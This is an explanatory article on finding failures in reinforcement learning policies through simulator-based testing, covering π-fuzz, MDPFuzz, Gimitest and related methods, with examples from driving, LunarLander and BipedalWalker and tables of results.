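# Testing reinforcement learning policies in simulators instead of against formal models

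## Policies, simulators and formal models

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a function that takes the current state of the environment and returns an action. The function is now usually a neural network. Researchers have trained policies to play Go and video games, control robots and drive cars. When a bad action can injure someone, developers need to know which situations make the policy fail. They can run the policy in a simulator of its environment from many different starting points and look for runs that end badly, or they can write a mathematical model of the environment and calculate which outcomes the policy can lead to.

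### A car on a two-lane highway

In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues built a small driving game that can illustrate all the terms. The road has two lanes and a finite length. Cars in the left lane are fast, cars in the right lane are slow, and none of them changes lane or speed. Other cars may enter or leave the road at random. The policy controls one more car, which starts at the beginning of the road and has to reach the end without hitting anything. At each step it can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The policy loses 100 points if it crashes, which ends the game, and gains 100 if it reaches the end of the road.

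The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T$ and a set $S_0$ of initial states. For every state and action, $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state, so on the highway it accounts for the random behavior of the traffic. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. Many papers also include the rewards in the definition, along with a discount factor that shrinks a reward for every step it takes to arrive. The rewards are necessary for training but not for finding crashes.

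A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. Following it from a state $s_0$ produces a run, which is a sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ in which each action is the one $\pi$ assigns to the state before it. In a driving simulator, two runs from the same state can differ because the traffic can behave differently. The test state is the state from which a tester starts a run. For the driving simulator CARLA, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the test state with 66 numbers, which cover the route, the weather, the initial state of the car and the positions of other vehicles.

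A run fails if any of its states meets a failure condition, written $\varphi$. The tester chooses this condition, and it need not describe a disaster. In the CARLA experiments of Kang and colleagues, a run counts as a "crash" if the car hits something or has not reached its destination after 200 steps.

An oracle is the rule that decides whether a test has revealed a fault. The simplest kind, used in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is a function that takes a finished run and returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. People who test image classifiers often use a stricter rule, in which they alter the input in a way that should not matter and treat any change in the output as an error. That rule suits policies badly, because a policy can often recover from a bad decision at later steps. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) ran a driving policy 1,000 times for ten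 seconds each, or 100 decisions per run, and forced the steering hard left or hard right at randomly chosen moments. With one decision in a hundred forced, no run ended in a collision. With a quarter forced, 6% of runs did, and with half forced, 11.5% did. An oracle for policies therefore has to be based on the outcome of the run. Even so, a crash may not be the policy's fault, since the traffic may have made it unavoidable. Eniser and colleagues therefore use the word "bug" only for failures that some other policy would have avoided or made less likely.

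### Listing the probabilities, or sampling from them

The transition function of an MDP can be available as a formal model or as a simulator, and most of what a tester can claim depends on which one they have. A formal model gives the probability of each possible next state. For example, taking a certain action in a certain state might lead to state X with probability 0.9 and state Y with probability 0.1. A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns one randomly drawn next state, but not the probabilities.

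Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* draws the same distinction between a "distribution model" and a "sample model", using the sum of a dozen dice as an example. A sample model throws the dice and adds them up, while a distribution model gives every possible sum, from 12 to 72, with its probability. Twelve sixes come up about once in 2.2 billion throws. The distribution model includes that result, but someone who only watches the throws will almost certainly never see it.

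The same goes for crashes. Write $P_\varphi(\pi, s)$ for the probability that a run of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ fails. It equals 1 if $s$ already meets the failure condition, and otherwise

$$P_\varphi(\pi, s) = \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s))(s') \cdot P_\varphi(\pi, s').$$

The failure probability of a state is the average of the failure probabilities of its possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. A finite formal model gives one such equation per state. A tool can solve these equations together, taking the smallest solution, to get the exact failure probability of every state, including states reached only through very unlikely events.

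A tester who has only a simulator cannot write these equations down, because $T$ is unknown. The tester can only make an estimate by repeating runs from the same state, and Eniser and colleagues use 50 runs. Suppose that in some highway state a lane change causes a crash only if a fast car enters the road at that moment, which has a probability of one in a thousand. A formal model includes that probability, but 50 simulated runs will miss the crash about 95% of the time.

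The main reason to prefer a simulator is that one is available. In a driving or robotics simulator, the next state comes out of a long computation involving physics, contact between bodies, the behaviour of other road users and many random draws. The code determines how often each outcome occurs, but nobody can read those frequencies off it, and where states consist of real numbers there is no finite list to write down. Pang and colleagues call the transition functions of complex real-world environments "difficult, if possible, to obtain". Testing requires far less than a transition function. Eniser and colleagues need a program that can draw a random initial state, set itself to a given state, take one step, and fix the random seed so that a run can be repeated. The common programming interface for such environments offers even less, and Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) assume only a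 "reset" and a "step" operation in *Gimitest*, a tool for testing policies.

Formal verification often has difficulty with large problems because a proof has to account for every possible execution, according to Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Treating the system as a black box lets engineers "trade formal guarantees for scalability", as Stanford AI Lab's *Black-Box Safety Validation* puts it.

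"Black box" can be ambiguous here, because a tester may lack knowledge of the policy, of the environment, or of both. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes deep statistical model checking, which requires a formal model of the task but no access to the inside of the neural network. It also describes a tool named ProVe, which requires the network's weights but can be used without information about how the environment behaves. Below, "formal model" always means a model of the environment.

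### Average reward, testing and verification

Developers ordinarily judge a policy by its average reward over many runs from typical initial states. Testing aims to find failures, so a tester can start from whichever states seem most likely to produce them. Any failure found shows that the policy can fail in that simulator, but a search that finds none doesn't rule out failures in situations nobody tried. Verification tries to cover those situations too, by proving that no run in a specified set fails or by proving a bound on the probability of failure. Corso and colleagues also count estimating the probability of failure from simulated runs among the tasks of safety validation. This falls between testing and verification, since it produces an estimate with a margin of error but no proof.

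*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise from multi-step methods. Step-wise methods check a single decision, such as whether a car's network can ever choose "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead and sensor noise is limited. They need no model of the environment. But a policy can pass the check at every step and still get into trouble, because small errors add up over a long run. Proving that the car never crashes, which is the kind of guarantee most people have in mind when they hear "verified", requires a multi-step method. The multi-step methods that compute which states a run can reach need the environment's behaviour to be known or at least conservatively approximated.

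Average reward can conceal failures in two ways. One is that fast runs can offset crashes in the average. On the highway, rewards shrink by 5% per step, so the 100 points for reaching the end are worth about 30 to the fastest possible driver. The policy that Eniser and colleagues trained averaged 21, and they describe it as well trained. A careful driver who never crashes and takes 30 steps would average 21.5. A reckless driver who makes the best possible time in nine runs out of ten and crashes at the twelfth step in the tenth would average 21.6, so the score does not distinguish the two.

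A day of testing found, on average, 553 test states in which the actual policy's risk of crashing was higher than necessary. The test generator uses random walks to steer the car into unusual positions, so this figure is not a crash rate for ordinary drives. It does show that a policy with a respectable score can still drive badly in many situations.

The effect grows as failures get rarer. In another of their tasks, a two-legged robot gets 300 points for crossing rough terrain and loses 100 for falling over. Falling once in a thousand runs lowers its average score by about 0.4 points, too little to notice. Their walking policy averaged 302, practically the maximum, but each round of testing found about 13 avoidable falls.

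The other way is that the failure never gets into the sample. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used just under 300,000 runs to train simulated humanoids to stand upright. Of the five they then examined, the median one fell once in about 110,000 runs. A tester who picks starting states at random would need more than 300,000 runs, more than the whole training took, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. Practical evaluations are much shorter and would show no falls, which creates what Uesato and colleagues call "a false sense of safety".

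They also give a version for real roads. Suppose a company decides that one accident caused by its car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Then the car should not be driven if it fails more often than once in 100 million miles, and the company would have to drive at least that distance to be reasonably confident whether it does. The average is a sound criterion in this case because it includes the accident at its full weight, but the company cannot measure it by driving the car.

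### From aircraft to learned policies

Engineers were using simulators to search for system failures before neural policies became common. Corso and colleagues survey this work for cyber-physical systems such as cars, aircraft, robots and planetary rovers, in which software and physical machinery interact over time. The engineer states a safety property, for instance that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. A search algorithm then looks for a sequence of disturbances in the environment that violates the property. Eniser and colleagues object that this literature assumes a correctly designed system can always avoid the failure, which is untrue in dense traffic.

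The other techniques came from software testing. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of randomly generated or mutated inputs, goes back to a study of UNIX utilities that Miller, Fredriksen and So published in 1990. In 1998 Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, which checks whether the results for related inputs are consistent with each other when the correct results are unknown. By 2018 metamorphic testing had been applied to neural networks for driving. According to Mazouni and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues changed the weather in images of driving scenes that year and checked that the network's output stayed the same. Such tests compare single outputs, while two methods presented in July 2022 at the International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA) evaluate whole runs. π-fuzz, by Eniser and colleagues, gathers test states by random walks and judges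 them by comparison with easier or harder versions of the same state. MDPFuzz, by Pang and colleagues, mutates initial states and keeps those that lower the reward or lead to unfamiliar sequences of states.

Interest in testing policies rose quickly around 2022. More than half of the 18 papers since 2018 that Mazouni and colleagues selected for their review dated from 2022 or the first months of 2023. Not all early claims have held up. When Mazouni's group repeated the MDPFuzz experiments in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), the fuzzer found more failures in most cases without its guidance towards unfamiliar sequences.

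That group, at Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, is still active and develops Gimitest. Stanford's work on cyber-physical systems has grown into a textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, which covers sampling-based search for failures before formal methods. The comparison by Kang and colleagues, from Tianjin University, appeared in July 2026 and tests five fuzzing methods against random testing on equal terms, which earlier papers had often failed to do. They deliberately chose policies that seldom fail by this field's standards, with failure rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% from random starting states, so a thousand random runs yield between 11 and 72 failures. The humanoid that falls once in 110,000 runs is a much harder target, and a method that does well on these policies may not do well on it.

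## Running a test and generating test states

Most of the difficulty in running a test is choosing the starting state. How freely a tester can choose it depends on which operations the simulator supports.

### What the simulator has to offer

Eniser and colleagues require four operations: `randomInit`, `step`, `setState` and `setSeed`. Random testing uses `randomInit` to generate its test states, and a more elaborate search can also use it to get new starting points. Calling `step` repeatedly produces a run if the policy chooses the actions, or a random walk if they are chosen at random.

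`setState` puts the simulator into any state the tester specifies. A test can start mid-drive, with the car already in the left lane and a fast car close behind. The tester can return to that state as often as necessary to estimate how likely the policy is to fail from there, or remove one of the other cars to see how the policy performs in the easier version. `setSeed` sets the number the simulator uses to generate its random draws.

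`setState` is the most demanding of the four because it has to restore everything that affects what happens next, including things the policy never observes. Gross and colleagues give the hidden dynamics of a physical system as an example. If the call restores only what the policy observes, two tests of supposedly the same state can start from different situations.

Many simulators have no such call, and some testers do without it. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) assume only that they can choose an initial configuration and a seed, and they don't look inside the policy or the simulator. A configuration is whatever settings the simulator accepts at the start. In LunarLander, where the policy fires engines to land a spacecraft gently, they use two numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 that describe the initial push on the craft.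 In BipedalWalker, the game with the two-legged robot, the configuration is a list of 15 stretches of ground, each flat or containing a pit, steps or a stump. That gives $4^{15}$, or about a billion, possible courses.

The weaker requirement limits which situations a tester can try. The spacecraft always starts at the top centre of the screen, so to test how the policy handles a tilted craft just above the ground, a tester has to find a starting push that leads there. With `setState`, they could start there directly. The advantage of the weaker requirement is that the policy flew the craft into every situation in these tests, so a developer can't dismiss a failure by saying the policy would never have got there, although the starting push may be unlikely.

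According to Gross and colleagues, most environments don't let users define the initial conditions. Their tool Gimitest gets around this by wrapping `reset` and `step`, the two calls that nearly every environment has, which means it intercepts each call and runs extra code before and after passing it on. Gimitest adds two functions before each call and two after it. In each pair, one function can change the simulator and the other can run a check. To choose a test state, the tester writes a function that runs just after `reset` and overwrites variables inside the simulator. The tester therefore still needs to know which variables to change, and in effect writes a `setState` call by hand for each new environment.

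Gross and colleagues tried this on several small games. In LunarLander they kept the ground fixed and varied only the initial push, which is described by two numbers, so they could plot all the tests on a flat map. Random testing showed that the policy was least safe when the push was downwards and to the right. In the board game Connect Four they varied the column of the first player's opening disc. The second player's policy always won for four of the columns and lost for the others. A tester can try all seven columns, but not every combination of the 66 numbers in a CARLA test state.

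The wrapper can also change things that aren't part of the state. Gross and colleagues had GPT-4 read the source code of CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, and write tests that vary the gravity, the mass of the cart and the length of the pole. Changing the gravity changes the transition function, so the policy runs in a different MDP. A failure in the changed MDP shows that the policy doesn't carry over to the new conditions, but it isn't evidence of a fault under the original ones.

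Gimitest can't yet run tests in parallel, and its developers haven't studied environments that rely on an outside simulator such as CARLA. A clean interface would help most in those environments. When Mazouni's group prepared *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, they found MDPFuzz's code deeply entangled with the code of the test environments, especially for CARLA, and had to go through it to separate the two. While doing this, they found bugs in MDPFuzz and changes to the method that the original paper had not mentioned.

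### Fixing the seed

A simulator's random numbers come from a generator that computes them from a seed, so the same seed always gives the same series. Eniser and colleagues set the seed immediately before each run. The next state then depends only on the current state, the action and the number of steps taken so far. A policy $\pi$, a test state $s$ and a seed $r$ therefore determine exactly one run, which they write as $E_r.\sigma[\pi, s]$.

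A developer can replay this run to see what went wrong, and again after retraining to see whether the policy still fails. The seed also allows fair comparisons. If a tester removes one car from a highway state and runs both versions with the same seed, the same new cars enter the road at the same moments, so any difference in the outcome comes from the missing car. This works only if the simulator draws random numbers at the same rate in both runs. If a lane change caused an extra draw, every later draw would shift and the traffic would differ between the two runs.

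Replay also depends on using the same software version, since an updated simulator may produce different events from the same seed. Eniser and colleagues published a 10.4-gigabyte Docker image, a file that packages a program with everything it needs to run, so that others could reproduce their results.

With a fixed seed, each test state is run with only one sequence of random events. If one run in ten from some state ends in a crash, a single seed will miss the crash nine times out of ten. Mazouni and colleagues fix all randomness in their experiments, so each configuration produces one run and one verdict. In LunarLander this includes the shape of the ground, so the thousands of tests in a search all use the same terrain.

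Testing each state with a single seed misses more failures in some tasks than in others. On the two-lane highway, where a crash often depends on which cars happen to appear, Eniser and colleagues found 553 states with avoidable failures using 50 runs per state, but only 71 using one seed per state. The difference was small in LunarLander, where chance only affects how hard the engines push. In BipedalWalker, one seed per state is enough, because nothing random happens after the ground and the robot's initial joint forces are set.

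A seed controls only the random draws that the simulator computes from it, and other things can vary between runs in CARLA. CARLA runs as a separate program that exchanges messages with the program containing the policy. Unless the tester makes CARLA wait for each action, small differences in timing between the two programs can change what happens on the road, so a crash may not recur under the same seed. The tester then has to repeat the run and report how often it fails, which is again an estimate rather than a yes-or-no result.

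### Impossible and hopeless test states

A tester who can set the simulator to any state can create states that don't fairly test the policy. Two cars might occupy the same spot, which can't happen when the simulator runs normally. Or the policy's car might be travelling at full speed two metres behind a stationary truck, which could conceivably happen, but no policy could avoid the crash. A program that only counts crashes would record both as failures.

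One response is to stay close to states known to be sensible. Pang and colleagues start from ordinary initial states and change them by small random amounts, for example by shifting the vehicles' starting positions in CARLA. If an environment comes with a module for validating states, they also use it to check the result. In BipedalWalker, the rules for building the course keep the obstacles far enough apart for an ideal policy to get past all of them, so every course that the random changes can produce is passable.

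In *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis with a revised account of π-fuzz, Enişer (2025) objects that someone has to work out these limits by hand for every task, which may be impossible for a complex one. Tight limits also keep the search close to its starting point, so it may never reach the more unusual situations in which a policy fails. The objection is weaker for BipedalWalker, where spacing out the obstacles was easy and still left a billion possible courses. It is stronger for city traffic, where whether a crash is avoidable depends on the positions and speeds of many vehicles at once.

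π-fuzz generates its test states with random walks instead. It starts from an initial state, takes some actions and uses the state where it ends up. Every state produced in this way is possible in the simulator, because the simulator's own steps led there, and nobody has to write validity rules. The problem returns on a smaller scale when π-fuzz judges a failure, since it then edits states directly. When Eniser and colleagues add a car to a highway state, for example, they place it at a safe distance from the policy's car.

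A random walk can still end in a state where failure is unavoidable. For example, firing a spacecraft's engines at random soon sends it into an uncorrectable tumble. Enişer took LunarLander states in which the policy had failed and searched through the possible continuations for up to 15 minutes per state. A crash was unavoidable in at least half of these states. π-fuzz relies on its oracle to filter out such states afterwards, so the time spent generating and running them is wasted.

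Some sequences of actions also lead to states that the policy itself would not reach. A well-trained car may never drift into the left lane at low speed with a fast car right behind it, but a random walk can put it there. If the policy then crashes, the crash may have been avoidable and the policy may clearly have chosen badly. Even so, the accident would never have happened if the policy had driven from the start of the road.

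Such a failure matters if a human driver can hand over control halfway along the road, since the policy then has to deal with a situation it didn't create. It also matters if the real car will sometimes respond to commands differently from the simulated one and end up off its usual course. The random walk doesn't model either case, and it isn't designed to produce unusual situations as often as handovers or mechanical trouble would.

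Test states can also come from a search, rather than being set by hand or reached by random walks. Mazouni and colleagues describe a method by Tappler and colleagues in which a search algorithm first looks for a way to complete the task, backing up whenever it hits a dead end. From the states explored along the way, the method picks out "boundary states", which trigger unsafe decisions, so the tests target dangerous moments from the start. But the initial search can take very long when the task is hard, and it may not find any boundary states.

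### How π-fuzz builds its pool

π-fuzz collects test states in a pool and runs the policy on them once the pool is complete. It builds the pool as follows.

1. Put one random initial state into the pool.
2. With probability 0.8, pick a random state from the pool. Otherwise draw a new random initial state.
3. Set the simulator to that state and draw a random whole number $k$ between 0 and a maximum walk length.
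4. Take $k$ steps. With probability 0.2, sample all $k$ actions from the policy. Otherwise choose all of them uniformly at random.
5. Compare the state at the end of the walk with every state in the pool. Add it if it is far enough from all of them, and discard it otherwise.
6. Return to step 2 until the time runs out.

The maximum walk length is 3 on the highway, where random driving quickly leads to a crash, and 25 in the other two games. Although three steps cover little of the road, most walks start from a state already in the pool, usually the end of an earlier walk, so a chain of walks can extend far into the task. Enişer calls the pool states "stepping stones". If the probability in step 2 were much below 0.8, too many walks would start from the beginning and the search would explore too little.

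Step 4 can sample actions from the policy because the policy's neural network assigns each action a probability. In an ordinary run, the policy takes the most probable action. A sampled walk usually does too, so it stays close to the policy's normal course, but it sometimes takes another action. π-fuzz chooses between sampled and random actions once per walk, so the figure of 0.2 means that one walk in five samples its actions from the policy.

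The text of the paper's 2022 workshop version describes this correctly, but the pseudo-code has the two branches reversed. As printed, the pseudo-code would let the policy steer four out of five walks, and setting the probability to zero would let it steer every walk instead of none. The branches are correct in Enişer's thesis, in a chapter based on the paper published at ISSTA.

For step 5, π-fuzz treats each state as a list of numbers $(v_1, \dots, v_n)$ and uses the ordinary Euclidean distance,

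$$d(s, s') = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i - v'_i)^2}.$$

A new state $s'$ enters the pool $P$ only if $\min_{t \in P} d(s', t) > \delta$, where $\delta$ is a threshold that the tester sets for each task. In the thesis it is 3.6 for the highway, 0.65 for LunarLander and 2.0 for BipedalWalker. The highway value came from looking at pictures of states and judging how different they appeared. The distance $d$ adds up differences in quantities such as position, speed and angle as if they all had the same unit, so quantities with larger numerical values count for more. Two states can also be far apart because of a car that doesn't affect what the policy does next.

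### Does sampling the policy help, and what does the filter cost?

Eniser and colleagues tested both features by running π-fuzz in each of the three games with and without walks that follow the policy, and with and without the distance filter. They ran every combination eight times, for up to 24 hours each time, and counted the failures that a fixed-seed oracle identified as avoidable. Enişer's thesis contains a second set of results from the same design. Each table cell gives the average count without policy walks, followed by the average count with them.

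| Game | 2022, filter on | 2022, filter off | 2025, filter on | 2025, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 66.5 → 71.2 | 98.0 → 96.2 | 50.5 → 73.5 | 90.7 → 116.5 |
| LunarLander | 22.5 → 59.1 | 198.7 → 336.2 | 15.3 → 34.6 | 167.2 → 261.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 13.8 → 13.3 | 19.1 → 12.8 | 13.0 → 13.3 | 13.7 → 14.5 |

Following the policy clearly helps in LunarLander. In the 2022 results, it raised the count from 22.5 to 59.1 with the filter on, a factor of 2.6, and from 198.7 to 336.2 with the filter off, a factor of 1.7. The 2022 text incorrectly states that the count more than doubled in both cases; it did so only with the filter on. The thesis says only that the policy walks find "significantly more bugs". The gain probably arises because walks that follow the policy keep the spacecraft flyable for longer. Purely random walks produce many hopeless states in which the craft is tumbling,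 and failures from those states don't count.

The evidence is weaker in the other games. With policy walks, the 2022 failure counts for the highway and BipedalWalker went down in three of four comparisons, while the 2025 counts went up in all four, though by less than one failure each time for BipedalWalker. The highway count without policy walks and with the filter on fell from 66.5 to 50.5 between the two versions, although the thesis describes the same highway policy and settings. Differences of that size make it hard to attribute a change of a few failures to the policy walks. The LunarLander results aren't directly comparable because the thesis uses a better policy (average reward 205 instead of 175) and a slightly higher distance threshold.

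Running times in the thesis help explain the LunarLander result. With the filter on, π-fuzz took an average of 158 seconds to find another state for the pool when all walks were random, and 82 seconds when some followed the policy. It could therefore test nearly twice as many states in a day, which would account for most of the increase from 15.3 to 34.6. With the filter off, a new state took 0.004 seconds either way, so faster generation can't explain the increase from 167.2 to 261.0, and the states themselves must have been more productive.

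The filter lowers the failure count partly by slowing the search. A search that accepts almost everything finds a new LunarLander state in a few thousandths of a second, while the filtered search takes more than a minute. As the pool fills up, more candidates lie too close to a state already in it, and π-fuzz has to compare each candidate with a longer list. At 82 seconds per state, a full day yields only about 1,050 test states. The filter also discards states that resemble earlier ones, even when the policy would have failed from them. In the 2025 results with policy walks, it reduced the failure count from 261.0 to 34.6 in LunarLander, but only from 14.5 to 13.3 in BipedalWalker.

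In return, the remaining failures are more spread out. In the 2025 LunarLander results with policy walks, the two closest failing states were 0.7 apart with the filter and about 0.03 apart without it. Most of that difference is built in, because the filter rejects states closer than 0.65. The average distance between failing states is better evidence, and it rose from 1.0 to 1.6 with the filter. It also rose in the other two games, from 10.5 to 12.1 on the highway and from 2.7 to 3.8 in BipedalWalker. The one exception in the 2022 results is a slight drop on the highway, from 12.8 to 12.1. All of these distances are between starting states, and two very different starting states can still lead to the same kind of crash.

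Enişer concludes that the choice depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants confidence that a policy works in many situations should prefer variety, while someone who wants material for retraining may prefer a large number of failures. Variety might help retraining too, if different failures expose different weaknesses. In a small retraining trial, Enişer started some training runs from states where earlier tests had found failures. On the highway, this led to policies with fewer avoidable failures and no loss of reward. In LunarLander, the benefit appeared only in policies that earned about 3% less reward, and in BipedalWalker there was no benefit. The trial used states that had passed a distance filter and did not compare them with a larger, unfiltered set, so it does not show which is better for retraining.

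## Guiding the search for failures

π-fuzz fills its pool of test states before it tests the policy from any of them, so the outcome of one test can't influence which state comes next. Random testing makes no use of earlier results either. When failures are rare, both spend most of their runs on states that the policy handles well. Guided methods use the results of earlier runs, or data left over from training, to choose states where a failure is more likely.

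### When random testing becomes too slow

If a policy fails from a fraction $p$ of the possible test states, random testing needs an average of $1/p$ runs to find one failure. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run in a realistic simulator can take tens of seconds. At 30 seconds per run, finding a failure takes 100 minutes on average if the policy fails 0.5% of the time, which many developers could accept. At that speed, a failure as rare as the simulated humanoid's fall, which happens once in 110,000 runs, would take an average of 38 days to find.

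A guided search can only beat an unguided one if something measurable changes on the way to a failure. Suppose a car gets through a junction comfortably when it starts 20 metres away, brakes hard when it starts 15 metres away, and crashes when it starts 12 metres away. If hard braking reduces the reward, a search that follows falling reward will move towards the crash. If the reward stays the same right up to the crash, it cannot guide the search.

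Guidance also takes time to compute. If it doubles the time per test, a guided search has to find twice as many failures per test to match an unguided one in the same total time.

### Signals that a search can follow

Low reward is the easiest signal to use because the environment usually computes it already. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) points out that it can mislead, since a car that ignores a stop sign arrives sooner and may earn more reward. The paper's method, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm to recombine and alter recorded runs, favouring those with low reward, a high predicted probability of failure, and actions that the policy barely prefers to the next best one. It found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of runs in two small control tasks, Cart-Pole and Mountain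 Car.

A surrogate is a model that predicts the result of a run with less computation than simulating it. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023), the surrogate is a classifier that learns from the policy's successes and failures during training. Their tool, Indago, alters test states to raise the predicted probability of failure and runs the policy only from the most promising ones. Across three tasks, it found 50% more failures than an earlier method by Uesato and colleagues, which draws many random states and runs the policy from those with the highest predictions. Pang and colleagues object that a predictor trained on past failures may not help find new kinds of failure. Indago's classifier also learns partly from mistakes that the finished policy no longer makes.

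A tester can train a second agent to provoke a failure during the run instead of choosing the test state. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, trained a simulated factory worker to cause collisions with a mobile robot. The worker earned a small reward for every moment close to the moving robot and a large one for a collision. It often learned to step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, move away so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out, collecting small rewards. Rewarding only the riskiest moment of each run stopped this behavior, and the worker then caused more collisions than random movements in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19. The robot had a conventional controller rather than a learned policy, but an agent trained against a policy could exploit its reward in the same way.

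### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

MDPFuzz, the fuzzer by Pang and colleagues, guides its search by how low a run's reward is, how sensitive the run is to small changes in its test state, and how unfamiliar the run looks. It needs each run's sequence of states and total reward, but no access to the internals of the policy or the simulator.

The fuzzer starts by sampling initial states at random, for two hours in the original experiments, and puts them into a pool. It runs the policy from each state $s_0$ and from a slightly altered copy, $s_0 + \Delta s$. If the total rewards of these two runs are $r$ and $r_\Delta$, the sensitivity of the state is

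$$E(s_0) = \frac{|r - r_\Delta|}{\lVert \Delta s \rVert_2},$$

where the denominator is the size of the alteration. If an alteration of size 0.5 changes the total reward from 80 to 60, the sensitivity is 40. A high value suggests that further small changes to the state will also have large effects.

MDPFuzz then repeats the following cycle until its time runs out.

1. Draw a state from the pool with probability proportional to its sensitivity. A state with sensitivity 40 comes up four times as often as one with sensitivity 10.
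2. Mutate the state by adding a small amount of random noise, and check that the result is valid.
3. Run the policy from the mutated state.
4. If the run crashes, record the state as a result.
5. If it doesn't crash, add the state to the pool if the total reward was lower than in the run from the original state, or if the sequence of states was unfamiliar. Otherwise discard it.

Keeping low-reward states moves the search gradually towards failures, and keeping unfamiliar ones is supposed to stop it from returning to the same few situations. MDPFuzz doesn't return crashing states to the pool, so it never mutates them further.

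### Measuring how unfamiliar a run is

A fuzzer can recognise an unfamiliar run by comparing it with every earlier run, much as π-fuzz's distance filter compares each new state with its pool, but this is slow. Pang and colleagues tried it on CARLA runs of 100 states, each described by 17 numbers. Comparing one new run with 1,000 earlier runs took 54 seconds, and with 3,000 it took 157 seconds. Their fuzzer otherwise completed a CARLA test about every 12 seconds, so these comparisons would have taken up most of the time.

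MDPFuzz instead estimates a probability density, which is high where earlier runs lie close together and low where there are few or none. For a run with states $s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}$ the density is

$$d = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{M-2} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

The factor $p(s_0)$ is the density of the first state. Each fraction is the density of moving from one state to the next, calculated by dividing the density of the two states occurring in succession by the density of the earlier state alone. Multiplying these factors gives the density of the whole run because, in an MDP, only the present state affects what comes next. This makes the estimation much easier because the formula needs only a density for single states, which have 17 numbers each in CARLA, and one for pairs of successive states, which have 34, while a whole run has 1,700.

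Two Gaussian mixture models supply these densities, one for single states and one for pairs. A Gaussian mixture model is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions,

$$p(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k \, \mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where the weights $\phi_k$ add up to 1, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ set the centre and the spread of each bell. MDPFuzz uses ten bells per model. After an unfamiliar run, it adjusts both models without going back over the earlier ones, so a comparison takes 0.25 seconds however many runs there have been.

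A run counts as unfamiliar if its density $d$ is below a threshold $\tau$, which is 0.01 in the experiments. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a new run has a density of 0.008, so MDPFuzz keeps its test state and adjusts the models. This raises the run's density to 0.048, so a similar run will no longer count as unfamiliar.

Pang and colleagues compare this measure to code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests has executed. The two mixture models describe only where the policy went in the tests so far. They can't replace a formal model of the environment, and high coverage would prove nothing about untested states.

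### The original results

Pang and colleagues fuzzed five policies for 12 hours each. Besides CARLA and BipedalWalker, they used ACAS Xu, in which a neural network steers an aircraft away from other aircraft, and Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. The ACAS Xu network and one of the CARLA policies learned from examples rather than by reinforcement learning, but MDPFuzz tests them in the same way. The figures are averages over three repetitions.

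| Policy | Mutated tests | Crashes | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 4.7% |
| CARLA, learned from examples | 3,167 | 88 | 2.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 6,602 | 124 | 1.9% |
| ACAS Xu | 161,543 | 136 | 0.08% |
| Coop Navi | 531,200 | 81 | 0.02% |

Pang and colleagues labelled the crashing runs by hand with the correct actions, then trained the ACAS Xu network further on these and ordinary runs. Another 12 hours of fuzzing found 29 crashes, down from 139 before the retraining. The average reward from 3,000 random test states barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74, so an ordinary evaluation would not have shown the improvement.

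To test whether measuring unfamiliarity helps, Pang and colleagues also ran a version of MDPFuzz that kept states based only on reward. They report that this version found far fewer crashes. In ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of crashes for about four hours. Then the reward-only version ran out of states to mutate, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours.

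The evaluation did not include random testing. The closest substitute was the initial two hours of sampling, which produced one crash for the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning, while two hours of fuzzing produced 27 on average. The sampling phase used some of its runs to measure sensitivity, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Some part of MDPFuzz therefore clearly worked in CARLA, though this comparison can't show which one.

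### Running the original code again

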